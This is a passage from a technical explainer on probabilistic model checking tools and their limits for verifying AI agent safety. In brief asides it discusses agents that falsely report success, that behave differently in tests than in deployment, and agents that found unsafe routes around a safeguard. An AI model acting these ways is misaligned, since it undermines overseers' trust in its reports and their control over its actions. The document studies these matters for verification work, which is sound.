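| IEC 61508, rare use | SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 per demand |
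| IEC 61508, rare use | SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 per demand |

The UK regulator HSE sets the boundary between rare and frequent use at one demand a year. By these standards, a stop command that works with probability 0.99 is weak, since a failure rate of 0.01 per demand meets only SIL 1. If a task takes an hour, "always fast" has a failure rate about a thousand times the SIL 1 limit for continuous use. The one-in-100-million target would be on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4, which is still ten times the limit for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

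The aviation figure uses the same arithmetic as the million-task example. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the goal for all systems together is at most one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each can have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. A developer who checks 100 separate hazards, each with its own formula, has to divide the total acceptable risk among them in the same way.

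The FAA also requires that no single failure causes a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. One could write this as A [G ¬(catastrophe ∧ failures ≤ 1)], in a model that counts failures. Meeting the numerical targets provides only "some, but not necessarily sufficient" evidence of compliance. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to put probabilities on crew errors, which is a reason to be cautious about models of AI oversight that assume some probability that a person notices the problem and presses stop.

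Another reason for caution in applying these targets to trained agents is that the targets mainly concern random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, notes that reliability calculations cannot always include systematic faults, such as errors in software or in the specification. According to itemis, one cannot meaningfully assess such faults in probabilities at all. IEC 61508 therefore adds requirements for the development process at each level. A trained policy's mistakes are closer to software errors than to worn parts, because every copy has the same ones. One can still model their probability by describing how often the triggering situations occur, but that probability changes when the agent moves to a new environment.

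### Severity

If a broken vase and a death are both labeled "harm", a bound on the probability of "harm" does not distinguish between them. The FAA avoids this by setting a separate limit for each category of severity, and a developer can do the same with several labels and formulas.

A bound on expected damage accounts for severity only on average. Losing 1 for certain and having a one-in-a-million chance of losing a million have the same expected loss. Chen and colleagues point out that such a bound doesn't rule out runs with arbitrarily large damage, so they extend rPATL with formulas that limit the damage along a run. In PCTL, one can add a damage counter to the state and bound the probability that the counter ever exceeds some amount, but this makes the model larger.

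### Labels

All these formulas use labels such as "harm", which the modeller defines by a test on the state. The model checker cannot check whether the test matches the meaning of the word. In an example in the PRISM manual, a state is "safe" if the temperature is at most 100 or the alarm is on. By this definition, a state with a temperature of 500 is safe as long as the alarm is on, and if the alarm gets stuck on, every state is safe.

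A concept like deception is harder to test for. To deceive someone is, roughly, to try to make them believe something one knows is false, so a label for it would need variables for what the agent tells the user, what is true, and what the agent believes is true. Unlike a thermostat, which stores the temperature in a known place, a trained network has no known place for its beliefs.

A developer could settle for labeling behavior as deceptive based on records, for example when a coding agent reports success but the log shows a failed test. This label would count honest mistakes as deception and miss an agent that misleads with true statements. The developer could instead have a language model judge the transcripts. The formula would then bound the probability that the judge's verdict is "deceptive", and the safety argument would have to account for the judge's error rate.

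Language models can also translate requirements into formal languages, but a well-formed translation may have the wrong meaning, and a checker can then correctly prove a formula that nobody intended. In their review of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck for verifying language-model agents. On one benchmark, which used a formal language for planning problems rather than temporal logic, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning. They rate the evidence for most of the review's main claims as very uncertain.

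### Claims that compare runs

Some safety claims compare a system's behaviour in different circumstances. A developer might want an agent to be equally safe whether or not someone is testing it. Let t be the probability of harm when the run starts in a test and d the probability when it starts in deployment. The claim is that t and d differ by at most, say, 0.001. For a fixed policy, a checker can compute both numbers and subtract. A claim about every policy needs a logic that can refer to several runs at once.

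*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) calls such claims hyperproperties because they relate several executions of a system. Many come from security. *HyperPCTL* (2018) introduced a logic that can express noninterference (a secret has no effect on what outsiders observe) and differential privacy (one person's data can change the probability of any output only slightly). It also gives an algorithm for checking formulas on Markov chains. For MDPs, *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues, 2020) proved that no algorithm can check every formula of the logic if policies may use memory and randomness, as a learning agent's policy may well do. The problem is decidable if policies may use neither.

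Many useful comparisons avoid this difficulty. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) studies claims that compare the probabilities of events. A checker can often verify these claims in polynomial time, even for policies with memory and randomness. One example is von Neumann's method for getting a fair coin from a biased one, which is to flip twice, take the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. In the paper's version, the probability of heads can vary between 0.59 and 0.61 from flip to flip.

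To compare heads-tails with tails-heads, the checker assigns a reward of 1 to heads-tails and −1 to tails-heads, then finds the largest and smallest expected reward over all policies. The worst policy uses a heads probability of 0.61 for the first flip of each pair and 0.59 for the second. A pair then comes out heads-tails with probability 0.61 × 0.41 = 0.2501 and tails-heads with probability 0.39 × 0.59 = 0.2301, so the final result is heads with probability 0.2501/0.4802, or 0.521. The final probabilities of heads and tails differ by about 0.04, well within the tolerance of 0.1 that Gerlach and colleagues checked.

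### Obligations and partial specifications

Makarova and Abbas (2025) argue in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* that rewards are a poor way to express social norms. Their example is a home-care robot that must remind a person to take medication, help them shower and make breakfast. A reward for speed is easy to write, but it is much harder to write one for the expectation that breakfast follows the shower on most days, and that the person may linger over coffee.

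Makarova and Abbas therefore use the reward only for the robot's mission and express the norms separately as obligations. An obligation has the form "the agent ought to see to it that φ", where φ is a PCTL formula. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose Markov chain satisfies φ.

In the running example, a penalty of 50 for harm, compared with 1 per step, was too small to keep the agent from choosing "fast". With the constraint P≤0.005 [F harm], the designer states the acceptable risk directly instead of searching for a large enough penalty, and the algorithm has to choose "always careful". The algorithm considers only policies without memory or randomness, so it can't find a better policy that is careful twice and then uses "fast" once. That policy also meets the constraint, with an average penalty of 1.93 instead of 2.

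In larger models the algorithm may also stop at a local optimum, where no small change improves the policy but a very different policy would be better. It does not yet handle conflicts between norms, and Makarova and Abbas tested it only on sample MDPs. Critics may ask why a threshold should be 0.5 and not 0.51. Makarova and Abbas answer that engineers often derive such numbers from the failure rates of components and from a broader argument about acceptable risk. That works for a motor or a sensor, but component failure rates don't determine how often breakfast may come before the shower. Someone also still has to define the labels "breakfast" and "shower" as tests on states.

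However, a specification can be useful without covering every norm. A proof that a robot stays off the stairs is valuable even if it doesn't show that the robot is polite. To build a shield, Pranger and Könighofer keep only the features of the environment that matter for one safety property. This makes the model smaller and avoids the need to define good behaviour in general.

A system can still satisfy the formula and fail in some other way. Gerlach and colleagues describe a network protocol in which computers on a ring pass tokens to their neighbours, and tokens that meet merge into one. The usual requirement is that, with probability one, a single token remains. A faulty version in which one computer never passes on its token also meets this requirement, even though the other computers end up permanently without a token. An agent that searches for ways to finish its task may find such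 gaps by itself. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of agents that carry out transactions with software tools, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

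## What PRISM and Storm can check, and how far their numbers can be trusted

A formula is useful only if a tool can check it on the developer's kind of model. PRISM and Storm are the best-known general-purpose checkers, and both are still being developed. PRISM 4.11 came out in October 2026 and Storm 1.13.0 in May 2026. Stochastic games need a separate extension, PRISM-games, whose version 3.2.1 came out in January 2024.

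The table covers four kinds of model besides Markov chains and MDPs. In a continuous-time Markov chain, moves happen after random delays instead of in fixed steps. An interval model gives a range for each probability. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state. In a stochastic game, several players choose actions. P stands for PRISM, S for Storm and G for PRISM-games. The table is not exhaustive, so a tool may still support a feature if the cell is empty.

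| Property | Markov chain | MDP | Continuous-time chain | Interval model | POMDP | Stochastic game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | P, S | P, S | P, S | P, S | P, S | G |
| Reachability within a number of steps or a time | P, S | P, S | P, S | S | | G |
| Reachability within a reward or cost limit | S | S | | | | |
| LTL | P, S | P, S | P | P | | |
| Expected reward | P, S | P, S | P, S | P | P | G |
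| Conditional probability | P, S | S | P | | | |
| Several objectives at once | | P, S | | | | |
| Long-run average | P, S | S | P, S | | | |

PRISM can check some safety properties only on certain types of model. A developer might want to know what fraction of the time a continuously running agent spends in a risky state. According to its manual, PRISM computes such long-run averages only for Markov chains, so the user has to fix the agent's policy first. The claim that a stop command works from every reachable state nests one probability inside another and includes a step limit. PRISM can check this claim on an MDP but not on a POMDP, where it supports neither nesting nor step limits.

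The research community compares its tools in QComp, a series of friendly competitions that name no winner. The first, in 2019, ran nine tools on 100 basic problems, and the second, in 2020, looked at how reliable the answers were. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) reports on QComp 2023, which had 19 tools and ten categories of harder problems, such as LTL, POMDPs and stochastic games. It describes support for these problems as in its infancy. Six of the categories included experiments, but the POMDP category used only three benchmark problems.

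Support has grown since then, notably for interval models. Storm 1.12.0 added interval Markov chains in March 2026, and Storm 1.13.0 added bounded properties of interval models two months later. *Artifact for "Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games"* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to games with interval probabilities in which the players move at the same time.

### One check from start to finish

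Volk and colleagues use Storm to analyse First Orchard, a game in which the player tries to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. Four trees carry four fruits each, and the raven starts five steps away. Each turn, the player rolls a die. Four of its faces show a type of fruit, and the player picks one fruit of that type if any are left. The fifth face moves the raven one step closer. The sixth shows a basket, which lets the player pick any fruit. Choosing that fruit is the only decision in the game.

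Storm first builds the state space. A state records the fruit on each tree, the raven's position and the result of the roll, if the player has rolled. While the game is still going, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 ways for some fruit to remain and five positions for the raven, which gives 3,120 combinations. Each combination has seven states, one before the roll and one for each of the six results, which makes 21,840. Adding 629 final states gives 22,469, the number Storm reports.

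Next, a graph search of the kind described for almost-sure guarantees finds the settled states, where the probability of winning is exactly zero or one. These include the final states and a few others. The players are certain to win if one apple is left and the die shows an apple, and certain to lose if the raven is one step away and the die shows the raven. Counting these cases gives 1,293 settled states.

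The other 21,176 states need numbers. Volk and colleagues also build a smaller version that one can partly solve by hand, with two trees of two fruits, a raven two steps away and a four-sided die. Suppose that one tree still has two fruits, the other has one, and the die shows the basket. Picking from the fuller tree leaves one fruit on each, with a winning probability of 19/24. Picking the single fruit leaves two on the same tree, with a winning probability of 20/27. The value of the state is the larger of the two, 19/24. Before the roll, each result is equally likely, so the value is the average over the four results:

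(19/24 + 20/27 + 19/24 + 13/36) / 4 = 145/216, or about 0.671.

The last term, 13/36, is the value after the raven has moved one step closer.

A checker can solve these equations in three main ways:

- **Value iteration** starts with one for the states where a win is certain and zero for all others. In each round, it recomputes every unsettled state's value from the current values of the next states. After n rounds, a state's value is the highest probability of reaching a certain win within n steps.
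- **Policy iteration** starts with some policy and solves the linear equations of its Markov chain. It then switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats until no switch helps.
- **Linear programming** treats the values as unknowns. It looks for the smallest values such that no action offers more than the value of its state.

In the running example, the linear program for the maximum probability of harm is to minimise x subject to x ≥ 0.5x and x ≥ 0.01 + 0.1x. The solution is x = 1/90, as before. The action "wait" would add the condition x ≥ x, which does not change the solution.

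For the full game, value iteration and policy iteration both give a winning probability of 0.6314. Value iteration took 0.015 seconds and policy iteration took 0.24 seconds. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) reports that most entrants in tool competitions rely on variants of value iteration.

The check also produces a winning policy, but as a list with an entry for every state. By default, the smallest decision tree that describes it has 15 layers, so a policy can be optimal and still be hard for people to review. Volk and colleagues found a short description only after they supplied the right concepts by hand, such as "this tree has the most fruit left", and searched for a good policy that is simple to describe. Their rule was to pick from the tree with the most fruit.

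Storm's default precision is 10⁻⁶. When Volk and colleagues loosened it to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 instead of 0.6314. This error of about 0.05 is within the requested precision, but a developer checking whether the players can win with probability at least 0.6 would wrongly conclude that they can't.

### When value iteration stops too early

Value iteration approaches the correct value but may never reach it, so the checker needs a stopping rule. Usually, it stops when the values change very little between rounds. By default, PRISM stops when no value changes by more than one millionth of its size. Users can choose an absolute limit on the change instead.

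Value iteration can have a large error even when the change between rounds is small. Suppose an agent monitoring a machine causes harm with probability 10⁻⁷ each second, finishes safely with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise carries on. Harm and a safe finish are equally likely, so the probability of ever causing harm is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and computes 10⁻⁷ in the first round. This change is below an absolute limit of 10⁻⁶, so the checker stops and reports a risk of one in ten million.

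If a single state returns to itself with probability r, the remaining error is the last change multiplied by r/(1 − r). For "always fast" in the running example, r is 0.1 and the error is a ninth of the last change. For the monitoring agent, r is 0.9999998 and the error is about five million times the last change. The rule therefore works well for tasks that end quickly but badly for agents that run for a long time.

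A relative limit helps in this example but does not solve the problem. Without a cap on the number of rounds, the checker would stop after about 912,000 rounds and report 0.083. PRISM stops after 10,000 rounds and gives an error message instead of a wrong answer. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that the result can be arbitrarily wrong on some inputs under either kind of limit.

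Value iteration for reachability starts from zero and rises, so stopping early underestimates the probability of reaching the target. This is cautious if the target is "done", but if the target is "harm", it makes the system look safer than it is.

### Putting bounds on the error

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once starting from 0 and once from 1. The correct value always lies between the two results, so the checker can stop when the gap between them is small enough. For the monitoring agent, the gap after n rounds is 0.9999998ⁿ, which takes about 69 million rounds to shrink to 10⁻⁶. A user who stops earlier can see from the gap how uncertain the result still is.

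The upper sequence may never meet the lower one. In the running example, the action "wait" creates an end component, which makes 1 an additional solution to the equation for the maximum probability of harm. The upper sequence therefore stays at 1 while the lower one approaches 1/90. To prevent this, the checker has to merge each end component into a single state and remove the actions that always stay inside it. Without "wait", the upper sequence goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 and eventually meets the lower one.

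Sound value iteration also tracks the probability that a run is still undecided, meaning that it has reached neither harm nor a safe end. For a Markov chain, let h be the probability of harm within n steps and u the probability that the run is still undecided after n steps. Among the runs that have ended, the share with harm is h/(1 − u). The method computes this share for every starting state and uses the smallest and largest shares to bound the probability that an undecided run will end in harm. The monitoring agent has only one undecided state, and after one round its share is 10⁻⁷/(2 × 10⁻⁷) = 0.5, so both bounds equal the exact answer.

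Optimistic value iteration runs ordinary value iteration until it stops, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and tests the guess by running one more round on it. If no state's value goes up, the guess is a valid upper bound. This is because ordinary value iteration starts at zero, below the guess, and raising the values of the next states can never lower a state's value. The values it computes therefore never rise above the guess, and neither does their limit.

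For the monitoring agent, the checker might add 10⁻⁶ to its first result, giving a guess of 0.0000011. One more round raises this to about 0.0000012, so the test fails and the checker continues. A guess of 0.5000005 would pass. The test adds little time when the first result is good. On the Orchard game, optimistic value iteration took 0.018 seconds, only slightly longer than the ordinary method. Hartmanns and colleagues consider value iteration, including the optimistic version, a sensible default, though other algorithms do better in some settings.

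A developer who wants to use a computed number in a safety case should find out which method produced it. According to its manual, PRISM uses plain value iteration for MDPs by default and has interval iteration as an option.

### Rounding errors and verified code

These arguments assume exact arithmetic, but most checkers use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Suppose a system can reach harm by two separate routes, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2. The total is exactly 0.3, so the claim P≤0.3 [F harm] is true. But in standard floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a checker that simply compared this sum with 0.3 would report the claim as false.

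Rounding can also hide a risk. If harm has probability 10⁻²⁰, the probability of avoiding it rounds to exactly 1. A checker that relied on this number would wrongly confirm that the agent avoids harm with probability one. The graph search avoids this error because it depends only on which transitions exist.

One remedy for rounding errors is exact arithmetic with fractions, which PRISM offers for relatively small models, but the fractions can become very long and slow the computation. The other is to control the direction of rounding. Interval iteration can always round the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up, so that the correct value stays between them, but the gap may then close more slowly or stop closing.

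Kohlen and colleagues used this second approach to build an implementation and proved it correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They first proved interval iteration correct for real numbers, including the merging of end components. They then replaced each real number with a floating-point lower or upper bound, and proved that every operation the algorithm needs preserves these bounds. The resulting low-level code runs inside an existing model checker, mcsta, at a speed competitive with other leading tools.

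The proof guarantees that the two numbers are correct bounds no matter when the program stops, but not that floating-point bounds ever get close to each other. Users still have to trust other parts of mcsta, such as the part that builds the model.

Some published algorithms and mature tools contain mistakes. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration has a subtle omission that causes a problem on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark set. They also report that mcsta's earlier implementation of interval iteration for expected rewards never finishes on some inputs.

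### Checking the answer instead of the program

Checking an answer is often easier than verifying the program that found it. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues extended Storm to produce a certificate with its result. The certificate is extra data that a small separate program can use to confirm the bounds.

The certificate for an upper bound on a probability is a number for each state, and the test is the one from optimistic value iteration. Suppose Storm reports that the maximum probability of harm in the running example is at most 0.012. One round of updates gives max(0.5 × 0.012, 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.012) = 0.0112. This is no higher than 0.012, so the bound is correct. A false bound of 0.011 would fail, because the update raises it to 0.0111.

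For a lower bound, it isn't enough to run the reverse test and check that no value goes down. The number 1 passes that test with the action "wait", since waiting leaves it at 1, so the test alone would accept the false claim that the agent can cause harm with certainty. The certificate therefore also gives each state a distance to the target, counted only along actions that support the claimed value. For a claimed value of 1, the only such action is "wait", which never gets closer to "harm", so the checker rejects the claim. For a claimed value of 0.011, "fast" supports the value and can reach "harm" in one step, so the checker accepts the claim.

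Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle/HOL that these tests are correct and generated a verified checker that uses exact fractions. They then tried to certify results for 447 problems, most of them from the standard benchmark set, with four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes for each run. At least one of the two ways they tried of producing certificates worked for 396 problems (89%). The other 51 results lack a proof but may still be correct.

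Every certificate from policy iteration with exact arithmetic was valid. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding produced many invalid ones, probably because of rounding errors. An error in the last digit of one state's value is enough to make a certificate invalid, so an invalid certificate doesn't show that the reported probability is badly wrong. Rounding in a safe direction helped. Mixing a little of each old value into the new one also helped, because it makes the values move steadily in one direction and leaves more room for small errors.

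Producing certificates typically took up to twice as long as a plain check when using exact policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long when using interval iteration. Chatterjee and colleagues also found bugs in their new code by checking the certificates during development.

A certificate covers only the MDP that Storm built from the developer's description. That translation is unverified, as is the code that exports the model and reads it into the checker. If a bug in Storm drops a transition to "harm", the verified checker can confirm a bound that holds for the model it received but not for the one the developer described.

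### When the agent can't see the whole state

In a POMDP, each state has an observation, and the agent can base its choices only on its past observations and actions. In a small example from the PRISM manual, a hidden variable takes the value 1, 2 or 3 with probability 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 respectively, and the agent has to guess it. The best policy always guesses 3 and is right with probability 0.6. If the agent could see the variable, as in an MDP, it would always be right.

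If an MDP check shows that no policy exceeds a harm probability of 0.01, that bound also holds for an agent with limited information, because every policy that uses only observations is also a policy of the MDP with full information. A check showing that a safe policy exists can be too optimistic, because that policy may depend on information the agent can't observe, as in the rPATL example with hidden instructions.

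To find the best policy for a POMDP, checkers keep track of the agent's belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Suppose 10% of documents contain malicious instructions, and a scanner flags 90% of the malicious documents and 10% of the clean ones. One flag raises the probability that a document is malicious from 0.1 to 0.5. If independent second and third scans also flag it, the probability rises to 0.9 and then to 0.988. Treating each belief as a state turns the POMDP into an MDP, but generally one with infinitely many states, since every new observation can lead to a new belief.

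Volk and colleagues note that verification of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer for every model. This is true even if the agent observes nothing, so that its policy is a fixed list of actions. The probabilities in such a model can encode counters of unlimited size, and two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program. An algorithm that always determined whether some list of actions reaches the target with more than a given probability could therefore determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

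Some questions about POMDPs remain decidable. With a fixed limit on the number of steps, only finitely many sequences of observations are possible, so an algorithm can in principle compare all the policies. To decide whether an agent can avoid harm with certainty, an algorithm only needs to track the set of states the agent might be in, and a finite model has finitely many such sets. If the policy is already fixed and has finite memory, combining it with the POMDP gives an ordinary finite Markov chain, which can be checked even though finding the best or worst policy is undecidable in general.

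For the general problem, Storm explores part of the space of beliefs and returns a lower and an upper bound. Volk and colleagues tried this on a version of Orchard in which the players can see which trees still have fruit but not how much. Both bounds were 0.63135, the same as with full information, because the players know how much fruit there was at the start and can count what they pick. In another version, someone secretly steals some fruit before the game. The best winning probability is 0.66574 for players who can see all the fruit and 0.65986 for players who can't, and the second number took much longer to compute.

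The bounds can be further apart than this. PRISM also returns two bounds, which it gets by approximating the beliefs with a finite grid. Its manual suggests a finer grid if they are far apart, but that takes more time and memory. If the bounds for the lowest achievable probability of harm are 0.001 and 0.2, a developer can't tell from them whether a policy with a risk below 0.01 exists.

PRISM also requires that the agent can observe whether it has reached the target. A target label for harm the agent doesn't notice, such as a leaked password, violates this requirement. If the question is only whether harm ever occurs, the modeller can end the run at the moment of harm and make the final state visible. The added information doesn't help the agent, since it has no choices left to make. But if the agent is supposed to limit the damage after a leak it hasn't noticed, ending the run would remove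 the behaviour the developer wants to check.

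## Benchmarks: how the computation scales

The Orchard model has 22,469 states, and Storm solves it in a fraction of a second. Other models are much larger, because a model can have as many states as there are combinations of its variables' values. Thirty yes-or-no variables give up to 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion, and each additional one doubles that. Researchers call this growth state-space explosion. The number of states grows even faster with numeric variables. A robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 possible positions, two robots have 100 million joint positions, and three have a trillion.

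The checker only has to store the states that a run can reach. If the 30 variables are lights on a panel and exactly one light is on at a time, there are only 30 states. Adding a counter can greatly increase the number of states. For example, one that tracks damage from 0 to 1,000 can multiply it by 1,001. For properties that limit a running total, such as total damage, Storm can avoid the counter by running a series of checks on the original model. This saves memory and, according to Hensel and colleagues, often time.

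A checker that lists every transition explicitly needs memory roughly proportional to the number of transitions. If each transition takes 16 bytes, eight for the probability and eight for the index of the next state, a model with 30 yes-or-no variables and two transitions per state takes 34 GB. With 32 variables it takes 137 GB, too much for a machine with 128 GB.

### Costs in the model and in the formula

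A description of 30 on-off switches fits on a page, but the switches have about a billion possible states. The number of states can therefore be exponential in the length of the description. Once the checker has the list of states, the remaining work is polynomial in the length of that list, because linear programming solves the equations in polynomial time. The total time can still be exponential in the length of the description. If a method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, adding a yes-or-no variable that doubles the number of states makes it eight times slower, and adding ten such variables makes it about a billion times slower.

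Value iteration, the method most tools use, isn't guaranteed to run in polynomial time. Suppose an agent has to pass 30 checks in a row, each with probability 0.5, and starts again after any failure. Once it has passed them all, it either causes harm or finishes safely, with equal probability. The model has only 33 states, and the probability of harm is 0.5. But a run takes about two billion steps on average, so value iteration needs billions of rounds to get close to the answer. Solving a linear program with 33 unknowns gives the answer almost immediately.

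Tools still generally use value iteration because most models are less extreme. *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes linear programming as quite slow in practice and unable to scale to larger MDPs. Another reason is that value iteration's memory use grows only linearly with the model. Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025) write in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* that they know of no linear-programming method for MDPs with this property.

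An algorithm is strongly polynomial if its number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013), a 1995 paper that went online later, reported that no such algorithm was known for MDPs. Ye later found one for problems with a fixed discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The bound in *Randomized Linear Programming Solves the Discounted Markov Decision Problem* (2017) shows the limitation of this result, since the number of rounds grows without limit as the discounting disappears. Safety properties such as F harm have no discounting, because late harm counts as much as early harm. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) that OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming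 in November 2026. It also covers undiscounted properties, because a linear program can express them, but it doesn't reduce the number of states.

LTL formulas require extra computation. The checker translates the formula into an automaton, a state machine that tracks how much of the pattern has occurred in a run. It then checks a combined model whose states each pair a system state with an automaton state. In the worst case, the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the formula's length, n. If it grows as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, it reaches about 4.3 billion states at n = 5. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved, without relying on any unproved conjecture, that no algorithm can avoid doubly exponential computation in general.

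Andriushchenko and colleagues write in their QComp 2023 report that, about ten years earlier, PRISM's translator turned one fairness requirement into an automaton with 4 states and a combination of two into one with over 10,000. After a week, it had not finished translating a combination of three. Combining Orchard with an automaton of 10,000 states could produce a model with 225 million states. Newer translators produce much smaller automata, and PRISM includes ready-made ones for the most common properties. For short formulas, the size of the model is now usually a bigger problem than the size of the automaton.

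### Benchmark sizes and times

Hensel and colleagues ran Storm on 96 of the 100 problems from QComp 2019, with four processor cores, 12 GB of memory and 30 minutes for each problem. The table shows six of the configurations they tried. They counted a result as wrong if it was off by more than a thousandth of the correct value.

| Configuration | Solved | Out of memory | Out of time | Wrong | Not supported |
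|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list of transitions (default) | 73 | 16 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Decision diagrams only | 40 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 42 |
| Decision diagrams, then a partial explicit list | 67 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Merging equivalent states | 59 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Exact fractions | 43 | 27 | 12 | 0 | 14 |
| Automatic choice | 84 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

With the default settings, Storm ran out of memory five times as often as it ran out of time. The automatic configuration chooses a method based on simple features of the model, such as the average range of its variables. It did best, but its developers trained it on problems from the same benchmark set, so it may do worse on new ones.

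The QComp 2023 report includes larger models. For stochastic games, Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed one processor core, 8 GB of memory and ten minutes. The times below are in seconds and include building the model. Tempest extends Storm to games.

| Game | States | PRISM-games, explicit | PRISM-games, decision diagrams | Tempest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManyMec | 75,002 | out of time | out of time | 98.6 |
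| avoid | 1,436,404 | out of time | 240.8 | 12.9 |
| hallway_human | 2,025,000 | 50.1 | 4.0 | 101.3 |
| investors | 14,569,251 | out of memory | 62.8 | 171.2 |
| safe_nav | 17,052,941 | out of time | 110.8 | out of time |

The number of states poorly predicts how long the computation takes. ManyMec, a game with many end components, is less than 1/200 the size of safe_nav, but only Tempest finished it. Among MDPs, Storm took 1.3 seconds to compute long-run averages for a wireless network with 284,446 states, but 42 seconds for another model with 119,305.

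None of the methods in the table guarantees the precision of its results. Methods that do guarantee an error of at most one millionth solved games with up to 4.1 million states, but none finished the two largest games in time.

A recent method by Chatterjee and colleagues makes the numerical part faster. It guesses the value of one state, solves the rest of the model as if the guess were correct, and then updates the guessed state once. If the update raises the value, the guess was too low. In the earlier example of an agent that monitors a machine, suppose the guess for the probability of harm is 0.3. The update gives 10⁻⁷ + 0.9999998 × 0.3 = 0.30000004, so the true value is above 0.3. Halving the remaining range with each guess finds the value to within a millionth in at most 20 guesses, whereas interval iteration needs about 69 million rounds.

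On typical models the gain is smaller. Chatterjee and colleagues tried their guessing method and three older ones on 636 benchmark problems, with a ten-minute limit. At least one method failed on 162 problems, and on most of these all four did. Of the other 474, every method solved 170 within a tenth of a second, and on 135 the times differed by at most 10%. An older method was fastest on 83 of the rest, and guessing was fastest on the remaining 86. On those 86, guessing was on average 1.3 times as fast as interval iteration and 2.7 times as fast as optimistic value iteration.

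Hardware can also help. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) presents MOPMC, a model checker that handles several objectives at once and can run on graphics processors. MOPMC scaled much better than Storm and PRISM on a model with up to 100 objectives, even without a graphics processor. But MOPMC's developers designed this model, so the advantage may not carry over to others.

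One machine can routinely handle models with up to about ten million states, unless their structure is unusually difficult. At two transitions per state, an explicit list of the transitions takes only about 320 MB. But ten million states correspond to just 23 yes-or-no variables. Many systems have more than that, so developers need ways to shrink the model or avoid storing all of it.

### Decision diagrams

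A decision diagram stores a set of states as a series of questions about the variables, and reuses a node wherever the remaining questions lead to the same answers. For example, 30 switches have 537 million states in which an even number are on. Checking whether a state belongs to this set only requires going through the switches in order and tracking whether the count so far is even or odd. The diagram therefore needs one node for the first switch and two for each of the others, or 59 in total, plus two for the final answers.

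Orchard is also very regular. Volk and colleagues stored its 22,469 states in 88 nodes and its 44,954 transitions in 946.

The saving often disappears during the calculation. Value iteration assigns a number to every state, and states with different numbers can't share a final node. The diagrams then grow and operations on them slow down, so Storm can use a diagram to build the model and then convert the part that matters for the property into an explicit list. A model without a regular structure may not have a small diagram to begin with. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) reports that checkers now very often store models explicitly, and introduces a compact file format for exchanging such models between tools.

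### Merging states

Two states are equivalent if they have the same labels and offer the same choices, with the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent states. A checker can merge them without changing the answer. In Orchard, the chance of winning depends on how many fruits each tree has, not on which tree is which. The four trees can hold fruit in 5⁴ = 625 ways, but only 70 if the order of the trees doesn't matter. States after a die roll can also merge if they lead to the same position. Altogether, merging removed 95% of the states in Volk and colleagues' model, leaving about 1,100.

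The reduction depends on the property being checked. If the question is whether the players pick all the cherries, the cherry tree is no longer interchangeable with the others, and 175 arrangements remain instead of 70. Most merging algorithms need the whole model first, so they speed up the later calculation but don't help if the model is too big to build. Storm can sometimes avoid this by merging states inside a decision diagram before it lists any of them.

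A more aggressive method merges states that behave differently and computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability. If the bounds are too far apart, the checker splits some of the groups and tries again. It can derive the groups directly from the model's description, so the method works even for some infinite models. Hensel and colleagues note that deriving the smaller model often takes the most computation, and Storm supports the method only for reachability in Markov chains and MDPs.

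### Partial exploration

Runs reach some states so rarely that those states hardly affect the answer. In partial exploration, the checker builds only part of the model and bounds the effect of the rest. Suppose the maximum probability of harm within the explored part is 0.003, and under every policy a run leaves this part with probability at most 0.0001. Then the true maximum is between 0.003 and 0.0031.

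That is precise enough to check a limit of 0.01. To confirm a limit of 10⁻⁸, the checker has to explore until the probability of leaving is below 10⁻⁸, and by then it may have built nearly the whole model.

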